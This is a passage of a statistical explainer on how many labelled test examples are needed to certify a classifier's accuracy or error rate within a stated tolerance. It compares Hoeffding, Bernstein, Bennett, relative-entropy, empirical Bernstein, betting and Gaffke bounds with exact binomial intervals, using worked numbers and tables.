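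Their ε is the full width of the interval, so the running example's tolerance of one point either way means ε = 0.02. Their formula for the corrected Wilson interval then gives 9,700 labels, and Clopper–Pearson needs practically the same number. This is about 50 more than Chen's minimum because the computed interval must fit inside p̂ ± 0.01 for every possible score, whereas Chen only requires p̂ ± 0.01 to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time.

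Meggendorfer and colleagues found that Hoeffding's inequality needed the most labels in every setting they plotted, and they advise against using it to build intervals for 0/1 data. Corrected Wilson needs slightly fewer labels than Clopper–Pearson when about half the answers are right, and its advantage grows when the tolerance is wide. Clopper–Pearson needs fewer when the measured proportion is 1 in 10. They recommend Clopper–Pearson for proportions near 0 or 1, which is where most classifiers worth certifying are. The difference is negligible at tolerances as small as one percentage point. With 1,900 correct answers out of 2,000, the widths of the two intervals differ by less than 0.01 percentage points.

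### How low could any method go?

Kueffner and colleagues prove that no other valid interval can reduce the order of magnitude of the number of labels needed. Suppose a valid procedure always returns an interval of width at most w. The accuracies 0.5 − w and 0.5 + w are 2w apart, so no such interval contains both. An evaluator could therefore tell a classifier with the lower accuracy from one with the higher by checking whether the interval contains 0.5 + w. Because the procedure is valid, this test would be wrong at most a fraction δ of the time in either case.

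Two classifiers with nearly the same accuracy produce nearly the same test results, however, and an inequality from information theory limits how reliably any test can separate them. Applied here, it requires

n ≥ ln(1/(4δ))/(16w²).

When the accuracy may be near 50%, any valid method therefore needs at least on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² labels. Hoeffding's inequality gives a count of the same order, so other methods can improve only the constant factor.

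The constant in this proof is loose. With w = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, it gives a lower bound of only 252 labels. A direct calculation gives a much higher one. An interval narrower than two points can't contain both 49% and 51%, so a procedure that returns such intervals can be used to tell those two accuracies apart. The best possible test between them checks whether more than half of the answers were right, and it needs about 6,760 labels to be wrong at most 5% of the time. So no procedure that fixes the number of labels in advance can use more than about 30% fewer labels than Chen's 9,651, whatever shape of interval it returns. Going lower requires ruling out accuracies near 50%.

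## How much does a high accuracy save?

An owner who expects a classifier to be about 95% accurate can usually rule out accuracies near 50%, which cuts the number of labels guaranteed to be enough in the running example from 18,445 to about 3,750. The saving is possible because Hoeffding's proof uses the largest possible variance, 0.25, for every classifier. Three other bounds follow the same proof and change only that step.

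### Sharper bounds from the same proof

The proof multiplies together one factor per test example, E[exp(t(Z − p))], and Hoeffding's lemma limits the logarithm of that factor to t²/8. A correctness indicator doesn't need the lemma, because the logarithm is exactly

H(t) = −tp + ln(1 − p + p·exp(t)).

If H(t) stays in the proof, the chance of overstating the accuracy by ε or more is at most exp(−n(tε − H(t))). The best t is the one at which the slope of H equals ε, and substituting it gives

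Pr(p̂ ≥ p + ε) ≤ exp(−n·D(p + ε, p)), where D(a, p) = a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

D is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and p, in that order. It is zero when a and p are equal and grows as they move apart. Many textbooks call this result the Chernoff bound. It is the stronger, accuracy-dependent bound in Hoeffding's 1963 paper.

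The same argument limits the chance of understating the accuracy to exp(−n·D(p − ε, p)). For classifiers that are right more than half the time, this is the larger of the two chances, so it determines the count. In the running example,

D(0.94, 0.95) = 0.94 ln(0.94/0.95) + 0.06 ln(0.06/0.05) ≈ 0.00099211,

and n must be at least 3.6889/0.00099211 ≈ 3,718.2, or 3,719 labels. With a fixed margin of one point, then, a good classifier is more likely to score too low than too high.

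Bennett's inequality, which George Bennett published in 1962, uses less information. It needs only an upper limit σ² on the variance and the fact that no value is more than 1 above its mean. The proof relies on (exp(x) − x − 1)/x² increasing with x. Since t(Z − p) is never more than t,

exp(t(Z − p)) − t(Z − p) − 1 ≤ (Z − p)²(exp(t) − t − 1).

The average of Z − p is zero, so averaging both sides gives

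E[exp(t(Z − p))] ≤ 1 + σ²(exp(t) − t − 1) ≤ exp(σ²(exp(t) − t − 1)).

The best t is now ln(1 + ε/σ²), and the bound becomes

Pr(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−nσ²·h(ε/σ²)), where h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u.

Bernstein's inequality is older and simpler. The series for exp(t) − t − 1 starts t²/2 + t³/6 + t⁴/24, and each term is at most t/3 times the one before it. For t below 3 the sum is therefore at most t²/(2(1 − t/3)). With this in place of exp(t) − t − 1, the proof ends in

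Pr(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−nε²/(2σ² + 2ε/3)).

For small t, the logarithm of the factor is close to σ²t²/2 in all three bounds. Hoeffding's t²/8 is the same expression with σ² = 1/4.

Bennett's approach gives the relative-entropy bound if no step is simplified. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) derives the largest exponential factor for a variable with a given mean, upper limit and variance, and shows that a variable with only two values attains it. If the upper limit is 1 and the variance is p(1 − p), the two values are 0 and 1, so the variable is the correctness indicator. Bennett's usual formula is slightly looser, but it can also use a low variance in scores that take other values, such as ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1.

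### The two terms in Bernstein's count

Setting twice Bernstein's bound equal to δ, to cover errors in both directions, and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ)(2σ² + 2ε/3)/ε² = 2σ² ln(2/δ)/ε² + 2 ln(2/δ)/(3ε).

For the 95%-accurate classifier the two terms are 3,504.4 and 245.9, which add up to 3,750.4, or 3,751 labels.

The first term is Hoeffding's count multiplied by 4σ², the ratio of the variance to its largest possible value. At 95% accuracy this ratio is 0.19. The second term does not depend on the accuracy. It accounts for the number of errors having a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, because a single wrong answer can lie almost a full unit from the mean however small the variance is.

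The second term grows more slowly than the first as the tolerance ε shrinks. Halving ε to 0.005 quadruples the first term to 14,018 and doubles the second to 492. At ε = 0.05, the terms are 140 and 49, so the second is about a quarter of the total.

| Accuracy | Variance | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Bennett | Relative entropy | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 18,445 | 18,691 | 18,689 | 18,444 | 9,604 |
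| 75% | 0.1875 | 18,445 | 14,080 | 14,078 | 13,955 | 7,203 |
| 90% | 0.0900 | 18,445 | 6,886 | 6,882 | 6,833 | 3,458 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 18,445 | 3,751 | 3,743 | 3,719 | 1,825 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 18,445 | 977 | 948 | 943 | 381 |

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, Bernstein's inequality requires about a fifth as many labels as Hoeffding's at 95% accuracy and about a nineteenth as many at 99%. It requires more labels than Hoeffding's below about 56% accuracy, because its second term outweighs the small reduction in variance.

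Using one of the three sharper bounds matters much more than which one is used. At 95% accuracy they differ by 32 labels, so a planner with a calculator can use Bernstein's bound and need few extra labels.

The counts are still about twice those of the normal approximation because all three bounds, like Hoeffding's, leave out the factor for the shape of the tail. With 3,751 labels and a 95%-accurate classifier, one percentage point is 2.8 standard errors, so the chance that the estimate is off by more than that is about 0.5% rather than the allowed 5%. An exact binomial calculation over accuracies from 95% to 100% gives about 1,850 labels.

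The same saving appears in the width of the interval when the number of labels is fixed. Maurer and Pontil write Bennett's inequality in this form, and its two-sided half-width is

√(2σ² ln(2/δ)/n) + ln(2/δ)/(3n).

For large n, this half-width is close to 2σ times Hoeffding's. With 10,000 labels and a variance of 0.0475, it is 0.60 percentage points, compared with Hoeffding's 1.36.

### The variance is unknown

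Meggendorfer and colleagues advise against Bennett's and Bernstein's inequalities because the variance is unknown before labelling, and Bennett's inequality requires more labels than Hoeffding's if the variance is set to its maximum of 1/4.

Expanding h as a series shows why:

h(u) = u²/2 − u³/6 + u⁴/12 − …

With σ² = 1/4, u is 4ε, so the exponent in Bennett's bound is n times

(1/4)·h(4ε) = 2ε² − (8/3)ε³ + (16/3)ε⁴ − …

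Hoeffding's exponent is 2nε². The second derivative of h is 1/(1 + u), which is below 1 for every positive u, so h(u) is always less than u²/2 and Bennett's inequality is weaker at every tolerance and confidence level. The proof by Meggendorfer and colleagues mistakenly makes an exception for δ above about 0.69, because it limits the variance of the sum of n indicators to 1/4 instead of n/4.

The objection is therefore right when the planner knows nothing about the classifier's accuracy, but the loss is small. At ε = 0.01, Bennett's inequality requires 244 more labels than Hoeffding's, or 1.3%. Meggendorfer and colleagues study a problem where knowing nothing is realistic, because software has to estimate thousands of probabilities that could each take any value. The owner of a classifier usually knows more, for example from earlier tests.

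For 0/1 data, the objection also applies only to planning. Once the labels are in, an evaluator can test each candidate accuracy p using the variance it implies, p(1 − p), as Wilson's interval does. With 1,900 correct answers out of 2,000, the relative-entropy bound rules out accuracies below 93.57% or above 96.21%. The resulting interval is less than half as wide as Hoeffding's but wider than the exact Clopper–Pearson interval.

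*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) applies the same idea to a harder problem. A language model answers each benchmark question many times, and the goal is to estimate how its success rate varies between questions. Ye's method tests each candidate pattern of success rates with a Bernstein or Bennett margin based on the variance that the pattern implies. The alternative uses half the failure probability to set an upper limit on the variance, then applies that limit to every candidate. In simulations, the median width of Ye's intervals was 75% of the alternative's with 32 answers per question and 44% with 512.

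### A limit known in advance

Bennett's and Bernstein's inequalities stay valid when an upper limit on the variance replaces its exact value. *PRESTO* (2021), a method for estimating how often patterns recur in networks with time-stamped links, includes a short proof of this for Bennett's inequality. A larger variance always weakens the bound, so overestimating the variance means more labels are needed but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

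A lower limit on the accuracy gives that upper limit on the variance, because p(1 − p) falls as p rises above 50%. If the accuracy is at least 90%, the variance is at most 0.09. Each row of the table therefore also gives the number of labels to plan for when the accuracy is at least the value shown. An owner who expects 95% but is only prepared to assume at least 90% plans for 6,886 labels by Bernstein's inequality. This is 84% more than the 3,751 for an assumed accuracy of at least 95%, but 63% fewer than Hoeffding's 18,445.

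The assumption also holds for graded scores between 0 and 1. Such a score is never smaller than its square, so its variance is at most m(1 − m), where m is its mean.

If the true accuracy is below the assumed limit, the formula's guarantee no longer applies, but the formula overestimates the number of labels needed, which leaves some room for error. With 6,886 labels, the interval p̂ ± 0.01 still contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time for true accuracies down to about 77%. With 3,751 labels, it does so down to about 90%.

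Renggli and colleagues tested how many labels a high accuracy saves, using a handwritten-digit classifier that was about 98% accurate. They drew test sets of various sizes and compared the spread of the scores with the margins from Hoeffding's inequality and a variance-based bound. Both margins were wider than the observed spread, as they should be, but the variance-based one reached a given width with far fewer labels. At the running example's tolerance and confidence, Bernstein's inequality requires 1,692 labels for an accuracy of 98%, about an eleventh of Hoeffding's count. Renggli and colleagues mainly use Bennett's inequality for the difference between two models, which has a low variance when the models rarely disagree.

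### A pilot sample

If the owner has no trustworthy limit, labelling a small pilot sample can provide one. Hickernell, Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling*, develop this design for averages of simulated quantities, such as the payoff of a financial option. They estimate the variance from a first sample, multiply it by a safety factor, and use the result to choose the size of a second, independent sample. Charles Stein's two-stage procedure of 1945 required normally distributed data. Hickernell and colleagues instead assume a limit on how heavy the tails can be, since their quantities have no fixed range. Correctness indicators need neither assumption, because an exact lower limit on the accuracy gives an upper limit on the variance.

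Suppose the owner splits the 5% failure probability, using 1% for the pilot and 4% for the main sample. The pilot has 1,000 labels, and the classifier gets 950 right. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit at 99% confidence, BETA.INV(0.01, 950, 51) in a spreadsheet, is 93.16%. The variance is then at most

0.9316 × 0.0684 = 0.06372.

Bernstein's formula with a failure probability of 0.04 gives the size of the main sample:

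n ≥ ln(2/0.04) × (2 × 0.06372 + 0.02/3)/0.01² ≈ 5,246.4.

The owner draws 5,247 new examples, labels them and reports their measured accuracy ± 0.01. Including the pilot, this takes 6,247 labels.

The certificate can fail in two ways, with a total probability of at most 5%. The pilot's lower limit is above the true accuracy with probability at most 1%. If the limit is correct, the true variance is at most 0.06372, and the main sample's accuracy is off by a point or more with probability at most 4%. The main sample must be fresh because the pilot results determined its size. For the same reason, the owner can't add the pilot's answers to the final average and keep this guarantee.

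The design needs 2,496 more labels than it would take if we correctly assumed in advance that the accuracy is at least 95%. The pilot accounts for 1,000 of them, and the rest come from the lower accuracy limit and the smaller failure probability in the main sample. The design still needs fewer labels than one that assumes an accuracy of at least 90%, and nobody has to justify that assumption.

The size of the pilot makes little difference over a fairly wide range. If the pilot score is again 95%, a pilot of 500 leads to a total of about 6,350 labels and a pilot of 2,000 to about 6,850. A smaller pilot gives a looser limit, but a larger one uses more labels that don't count towards the final estimate.

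The pilot score matters much more. If the classifier gets 900 of the 1,000 pilot examples right, the total is about 9,800. If it gets 750 right, the total is about 17,100, only 7% below Hoeffding's count, and if it gets 500 right, the total is about 20,800, or 13% above Hoeffding's count. The pilot reduces the total only when the score is above about 71%. Renggli and colleagues, whose system can also make a coarse estimate before a fine one, say that the method helps only when the lower limit is high, and give 0.9 as an example. That is stricter than the arithmetic requires, but the savings at scores below 75% are hardly worth a second round of labelling.

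*Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical estimate of how many more labels are needed when the variance is unknown. It describes the running example's specification, an error ε of 0.01 at 95% confidence, as a common goal in evaluating language models. Its method divides the test questions into groups and labels more in the groups that contribute most to the uncertainty. The labels needed, as a share of the worst-case count, depend on the variance in each group, but a variance below ε^(2/3) saves no more labels if the method has to estimate it. If a close upper limit on the variance is known in advance, this threshold falls to ε. For ε = 0.01, the thresholds are 0.046 and 0.01. A 95%-accurate classifier has a variance of 0.0475, above both, so knowing a limit in advance should help little. A 99%-accurate one has a variance of 0.0099, and knowing a limit could reduce the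 labels needed several-fold, although the theorem leaves out the constants needed to calculate an actual count.

An owner who doesn't need the margin to be exactly one point can save labels by using the pilot only as a guess to size the main sample, and then computing the Clopper–Pearson interval from the main sample alone. The pilot then uses up none of the failure probability. With the pilot's limit of 93.16%, the normal approximation gives a main sample of about 2,450 labels, or 3,450 including the pilot. If the classifier scores 95% on the main sample, the interval extends just under one point in either direction.

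## What if the variance has to be measured from the same labels?

The pilot design uses some labels to put an upper limit on the variance, then leaves those labels out of the final average. With an empirical Bernstein bound, the evaluator estimates the variance and the mean from the same labels, then widens the margin to allow for the variance estimate being too low.

### The Maurer–Pontil bound

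Maurer and Pontil proved the version that most people use. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true mean − measured mean ≤ √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance, the sum of squared distances from the measured mean divided by n − 1. For right-or-wrong answers, V is p̂(1 − p̂) multiplied by n/(n − 1). The bound is one-sided. A two-sided interval gives each direction half of δ, so ln(2/δ) becomes ln(4/δ), which is ln 80 ≈ 4.382 in the running example.

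The first term is the main term of Bennett's margin with the measured variance in place of the true one. The second term doesn't depend on the scores, so the margin stays above zero even if they are all the same. This term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so it matters mainly in small samples.

The proof starts from Bennett's inequality, whose margin is √(2σ² ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n) for a true variance σ². The evaluator doesn't know σ, so Maurer and Pontil show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

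σ ≤ √V + √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)).

This works because the measured variance is stable when the true variance is small. Changing one score can lower nV by at most 1, and the squares of the largest possible decreases, one for each score, add up to at most n/(n − 1) times nV. A general inequality for quantities with these properties then limits how far V can fall below σ². The failure probability is split equally between Bennett's inequality and the limit on σ. Substituting the limit into Bennett's margin adds at most 2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1), and Bennett's second term adds at most a third of ln(2/δ)/(n − 1), which gives the 7/3.

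For a classifier that scores 95%, the two-sided margin is one point or less once

√(2 × 0.0475 × 4.382/(n − 1)) + 7 × 4.382/(3(n − 1)) ≤ 0.01,

which takes 6,036 labels. The first term is then 0.83 points and the second 0.17. A slightly more careful split saves about 400 labels. The two directions can share one limit on σ, so there are only three ways to fail, and ln(4/δ) can be replaced by ln(3/δ), which brings the count down to about 5,640.

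The pilot design took 6,247 labels in total, about as many as the 6,036 used with the empirical Bernstein bound. The pilot design fixes the margin in advance, so its main sample always gives ± 1 point, whereas the empirical Bernstein approach fixes the number of labels, and its margin is ± 1.31 points if the classifier turns out to score 90%.

The table gives the number of labels at which each method's 95% confidence interval stays within one percentage point of the measured accuracy. The last column gives this number for the Clopper–Pearson interval, rounded to the nearest 50.

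| Measured accuracy | Hoeffding | Bernstein, variance known | Empirical Bernstein | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18,445 | 18,691 | 23,913 | 9,700 |
| 75% | 18,445 | 14,080 | 18,422 | 7,450 |
| 90% | 18,445 | 6,886 | 9,828 | 3,800 |
| 95% | 18,445 | 3,751 | 6,036 | 2,200 |
| 99% | 18,445 | 977 | 2,495 | 750 |

Empirical Bernstein needs fewer labels than Hoeffding's inequality only when the accuracy is above about 75%. A smaller tolerance lowers this threshold, but not below about 70%, because empirical Bernstein's ln(4/δ) is larger than Hoeffding's ln(2/δ) however many labels there are.

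### Why right-or-wrong answers don't need it

In every row, the exact interval needs less than half as many labels as empirical Bernstein. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the accuracy determines the variance, and the exact interval narrows as the measured accuracy rises. The empirical Bernstein bound treats the variance as a separate unknown and widens the margin to allow for error in estimating it.

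For 1,900 correct answers out of 2,000, the empirical Bernstein interval runs from 93.05% to 96.95%. That is about two-thirds as wide as Hoeffding's interval but twice as wide as the exact one, so an evaluator certifying plain accuracy has no reason to use empirical Bernstein.

### Graded scores

The mean no longer determines the variance when scores can fall between 0 and 1. An average of 0.5 can come from answers that all score 0.5, with a variance of zero, or from equal numbers of zeros and ones, with a variance of 0.25. Binomial calculations allow for a variance of 0.25 even when every observed score is 0.5.

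In the chatbot example, graders rate answers from 1 to 5, and we want to know the average to within 0.04. If 1% of answers get a 1, 4% get a 2, 20% get a 3, 50% get a 4 and 25% get a 5, the average rating is 3.94. Rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1 gives a mean of 0.735, a variance of 0.0435 and a tolerance of 0.01.

Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 graded answers. An evaluator who knew only that the mean was 0.735 would have to allow for a variance as large as 0.735 × 0.265 ≈ 0.195, and Bernstein's inequality would then require about 14,600. The empirical Bernstein bound requires about 5,700 because it uses the small spread of the actual grades.

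The same applies when some mistakes count more than others. A company might count a lost customer email as a full error and a spam message in the inbox as a tenth of one. Each email then counts as 0, 0.1 or 1 errors, and the average is no longer a simple proportion, so the Clopper–Pearson interval does not apply.

### Guaranteed intervals on medical images

André and colleagues compared guaranteed and approximate intervals on real graded scores from 24 medical-imaging tasks. In 12 of the tasks a model outlines a structure such as a tumour, and in the other 12 it classifies an image. They used 19 trained models for each group, fitted a smooth distribution to each model's results, and treated that distribution as the truth. They then drew up to 10,000 artificial test sets at each sample size to see how often each kind of interval contained the true value.

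The scores were Dice coefficients, which run from 0 to 1 and measure the overlap between the model's outline and the reference outline. The benchmark was the t interval, the normal interval with a slightly larger multiplier for small samples. Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound both guarantee at least 95% coverage, so the comparison for them is about width.

Hoeffding's interval was typically more than three times as wide as the t interval, and about seven times as wide for models whose scores varied little. The empirical Bernstein interval was even wider in small samples and became narrower than Hoeffding's only at about 200 images. At 2,000 images it was still twice as wide as the t interval. That ratio falls toward 1.51 as the number of images grows, so even in very large samples empirical Bernstein needs about 2.28 times as many images as the t interval to reach the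 same width.

Many medical test sets are far smaller than that. André and colleagues cite a survey of segmentation papers from a 2023 conference in which the median test set had 62 cases. With 62 cases and a typical standard deviation of 0.22, the total width is 0.11 for the t interval, 0.34 for Hoeffding's and 0.50 for empirical Bernstein, which is half of the possible range and of little use to a hospital.

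Approximate intervals can also fail. The percentile bootstrap, a popular one, resamples the test set thousands of times and uses the spread of the averages. On a skin-lesion task where 98% of the images belonged to one class, six models had an accuracy of about 98%. With 50 test images, their nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true accuracy only 57% to 59% of the time. Around four in ten such test sets contain no errors, and every resample of an error-free test set is also error-free, so the interval has zero width.

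André and colleagues attribute the extra width of the guaranteed intervals to the requirement that the guarantee hold for every distribution. Newer intervals give the same guarantee with much less extra width, so most of it came from the particular inequalities used.

### Betting against a candidate mean

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build an interval by testing every possible value of the mean in an imaginary game. For a candidate mean m, a gambler starts with one unit of capital and bets on each score before seeing it. When the score Z arrives, the capital is multiplied by

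1 + λ(Z − m),

where λ is the size of the bet. A positive λ pays off when scores are above m, and a negative one when they are below. The gambler may choose a new λ each time using the earlier scores, within limits that keep the capital from going below zero.

If m is the true mean, Z − m averages zero, so no strategy can make the capital grow on average. Markov's inequality then limits the chance of ending with 20 units or more to 5%. If m is wrong, a sensible strategy makes the capital grow. The 95% interval consists of every m against which the gambler has not reached 20 units. Ville's inequality extends the 5% limit to the chance of reaching 20 units at any point in the game, which makes betting useful for stopping early.

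Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is 95% and the candidate is 94%. The best fixed bet is λ ≈ 0.177, which multiplies the capital by 0.95/0.94 ≈ 1.011 after a right answer and by 0.05/0.06 ≈ 0.833 after a wrong one. Over 100 labels with 95 right answers, the capital grows by about 10%. If the true accuracy were 94%, the average multiplier would be 0.94 × (0.95/0.94) + 0.06 × (0.05/0.06) = 1.

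A two-sided interval needs bets in both directions, so Waudby-Smith and Ramdas split the initial capital between a bet that the mean is higher than m and a bet that it is lower. With an even split, one half has to grow 40-fold to reach 20 units. At 10% growth per 100 labels, this takes about 3,940 labels, close to the 3,751 that Bernstein's inequality needs when the variance is known. Betting therefore has no advantage over the exact interval for right-or-wrong answers.

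In practice nobody knows the best bet in advance. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend

λ = √(2 ln(2/δ)/(n × estimated variance)),

with the variance estimated from the earlier scores only, and a cap that prevents any one bet from losing more than half or three-quarters of the capital. A poor estimate makes the interval wider but leaves the guarantee intact, because no betting strategy can beat a fair game.

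*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that Hoeffding's interval also fits this description. In its game, though, the gambler loses on average when betting against the true accuracy. Each score multiplies the capital by exp(t(Z − m) − t²/8), where t²/8 is the allowance from Hoeffding's lemma, which is too large for an accurate classifier. For a 95%-accurate classifier and t = 0.04, the value in the earlier proof, the average capital from betting against the true accuracy falls to about 5% of the initial stake after 18,445 labels. The gambler has to make up that loss before ruling out any accuracy.

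Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also derive a new empirical Bernstein interval from this approach. For large n its half-width approaches σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/n), which is what Bennett's inequality gives when the variance is known. Maurer and Pontil's interval has ln(4/δ) instead of ln(2/δ), so in the running example it is 9% wider and needs about 19% more labels. Even the improved interval needs 1.92 times as many labels as the normal approximation, because its derivation ignores the shape of the tail.

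One drawback of betting is that two evaluators can get different intervals from the same scores if they process them in a different order. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest shuffling the data many times and averaging the capital. On the other hand, the scores don't have to be independent, as long as each has the same expected value given the ones before it.

### Gaffke's interval

In 2005 Norbert Gaffke proposed a test that leads to a narrower interval, but could only conjecture that it was valid. Nikos Vlassis and Philip Thomas proved the conjecture in 2026. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues then worked out how well the interval performs in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026).

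To find the lower limit, the method adds an extra score of 0 to the n observed scores and takes a weighted average of all n + 1. The weights are the lengths of the pieces made by cutting a stick of length 1 at n random points. Over repeated random cuts, the lower limit of a 95% interval is the value that the average falls below 2.5% of the time. For the upper limit, the extra score is 1 and the limit is the value that the average exceeds 2.5% of the time.

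If 100 answers all score 0.5, Gaffke's interval runs from 0.482 to 0.518, the empirical Bernstein interval from 0.397 to 0.603, and the Hoeffding interval from 0.364 to 0.636, while the normal interval has zero width.

When K of n answers are right, the total length of the K pieces assigned to right answers follows the Beta(K, n − K + 1) distribution, whose 2.5% quantile is the Clopper–Pearson lower limit. The upper limits match in the same way. Gaffke's interval therefore extends the exact binomial interval to graded scores.

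Ming and colleagues prove that the interval's width approaches that of the normal interval, 2 × 1.96σ/√n, as n grows. They also prove that the interval always lies inside the one a gambler would get by picking the best fixed bet in hindsight.

Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, tested small samples by calculating every possible outcome for scores of 0, ½ and 1. He went through 3,321 mixtures of the three scores and recorded the lowest coverage and the average width of each 95% interval. With 30 scores, the results were:

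| Interval | Lowest coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 95.4% | 0.268 |
| Betting | 94.6% | 0.323 |
| Hoeffding | 99.1% | 0.470 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 100.0% | 0.847 |
| Student t | 31.4% | 0.251 |
| Normal (Wald) | 31.4% | 0.237 |

The betting figure is slightly below 95% only because Abraham approximated that interval numerically. The 31.4% for the t and normal intervals comes from mixtures in which one score in 80 differs from the rest. About 69% of samples of 30 contain no differing score, and the interval shrinks to a single wrong value. Coverage would be even lower if the differing score were rarer.

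Ming and colleagues simulated larger samples and compared Gaffke's interval with four other recent methods, including betting, on five distributions. Gaffke's was the shortest at every sample size, though they averaged each result over only five repetitions. They compared it more thoroughly with an empirical Berry–Esseen interval, which also approaches the normal width as the sample grows but requires a separate interval for the variance. The next table gives total widths for 1,000 scores. The Gaffke and Berry–Esseen columns are their simulated averages, and the other two are calculated from the formulas.

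| Distribution of scores | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Empirical Berry–Esseen | Gaffke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, mean 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.114 | 0.074 | 0.063 |
| 0 or 1, mean 0.1 | 0.086 | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.038 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.066 | 0.037 |
| Clustered around 0.5 (standard deviation 0.08) | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.011 |

Ming and colleagues computed the Berry–Esseen interval on a coarse numerical grid, which somewhat overstates its width. Across all their settings, Gaffke's interval contained the true mean in 94% to 100% of simulated samples. The 94% came from a setting with only 250 repetitions, so chance alone could explain the one-point shortfall from 95%.

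Ming and colleagues constructed another valid interval that is never longer than this one and sometimes shorter. At 95% confidence, though, their explicit improvement matters only for unusual samples, such as one where nearly all the scores are almost equal and one is more than fifty times as large. They expect little practical benefit from it. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) proves that Gaffke's bound is at least as tight as any other valid bound that ranks all possible samples in the same order, so a method can beat it only by ranking samples differently.

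According to the same paper, if the scores have different expected values, Gaffke's lower bound is valid for the largest of them but not necessarily for their average. This doesn't matter when each example is a random draw from one population, but it does when an evaluator fixes quotas, such as 500 legal questions and 500 medical ones. In that case, Hoeffding's inequality and Maurer and Pontil's bound are both still valid for the average.

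Computing the limits used to be awkward because they have no simple formula. Abraham's free Python and R packages find them in under a millisecond at any sample size.

For the chatbot ratings, Gaffke's interval comes within 0.04 of the average with fewer than 1,900 graded answers, compared with about 5,700 for empirical Bernstein. The evaluator can estimate the number needed by using the normal approximation, which gives 3.84 × 0.0435/0.0001 ≈ 1,670, and adding about 10%. As with right-or-wrong answers, a wrong guess at the variance affects only the width of the interval. Guaranteeing the tolerance before any grading takes about 9,700 answers, because the graders might give only 1s and 5s in equal numbers.

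## How many labels certify a very low error rate?

A margin of one percentage point is useful for a classifier that is wrong about 5% of the time. If the classifier is wrong 0.1% of the time, the same margin allows any error rate up to 1.1%. A company that filters a million emails a day could not tell from that whether to expect 1,000 mistakes or 11,000. The company needs either a one-sided claim, such as "the error rate is below 0.1%", or a tolerance that shrinks with the error rate.

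### Tests that allow no errors

Suppose the owner wants to claim that the error rate is below r, and will do so only if the classifier gets every one of n test examples right. A classifier with an error rate of exactly r passes with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, and a worse one passes less often. The chance of a false claim is therefore at most δ if (1 − r)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives

n ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − r).

At δ = 0.05 and r = 1%, this is 2.9957/0.010050 ≈ 298.1, which rounds up to 299 labels. For r = 0.1% it is 2,995 labels. These counts are one-sided, and bringing the upper limit of a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval down to 0.1% takes 3,688 error-free labels.

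For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so the count is about 3/r. Doctors use the same approximation to bound a complication rate from the number of operations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives 3/n as the upper 95% limit on the probability of a complication that has not occurred in n operations, provided that n is above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without the complication can rule out only rates above about 3%.

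Hoeffding's inequality is nearly useless here. With no errors observed, its one-sided upper limit is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), so certifying an error rate of at most r takes ln(1/δ)/(2r²) labels. For r = 0.1% this is about 1.5 million, or 500 times the exact count of 2,995. At two seconds a label, one person would need more than 830 hours instead of 100 minutes. The ratio between the two counts grows as r falls, because Hoeffding's is proportional to 1/r² and the exact count to 1/r. Bernstein's inequality needs about 8,000 labels for r = 0.1%, using the variance of about 0.001 at that error rate.

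### A worked comparison

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, compare the two kinds of bound on a threshold with a practical meaning. They propose testing whether a person or a language model understands a subject with questions drawn at random from it. The answers must score well on average, and "ridiculous" answers, which score zero, must be extremely rare. They set the maximum rate of ridiculous answers at about 0.00052 per question, so that a model has a 95% chance of getting through a 100-question test without one.

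The test uses the relative-entropy (Chernoff) bound. When no errors occur, the bound is exact, because D(0, r) = −ln(1 − r) and so exp(−n·D(0, r)) = (1 − r)ⁿ, the probability of no errors in n questions. After 1,000 questions without a ridiculous answer, the upper limit on the rate is 0.0030, which is too high. After 10,000 it is 0.0003, which is low enough. Meeting the threshold takes exactly 5,760 questions without a ridiculous answer.

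The reported figure for Hoeffding's inequality is over ten million questions, but it comes from a formula that omits the 2 in the denominator. The correct figure is about 5.5 million, which is still 960 times the exact count.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham put the price of human grading at $5 to $50 an answer. At $10 each, even the smaller number, 5,760 answers, costs $57,600, and the evaluators must pay again whenever the model is retrained. The threshold came from a 100-question test, and certifying it takes about 58 times as many questions. This ratio is ln(δ)/ln(1 − δ) for a test of any length, so certifying a model that should answer 1,000 questions without an error takes about 58,000 graded answers.

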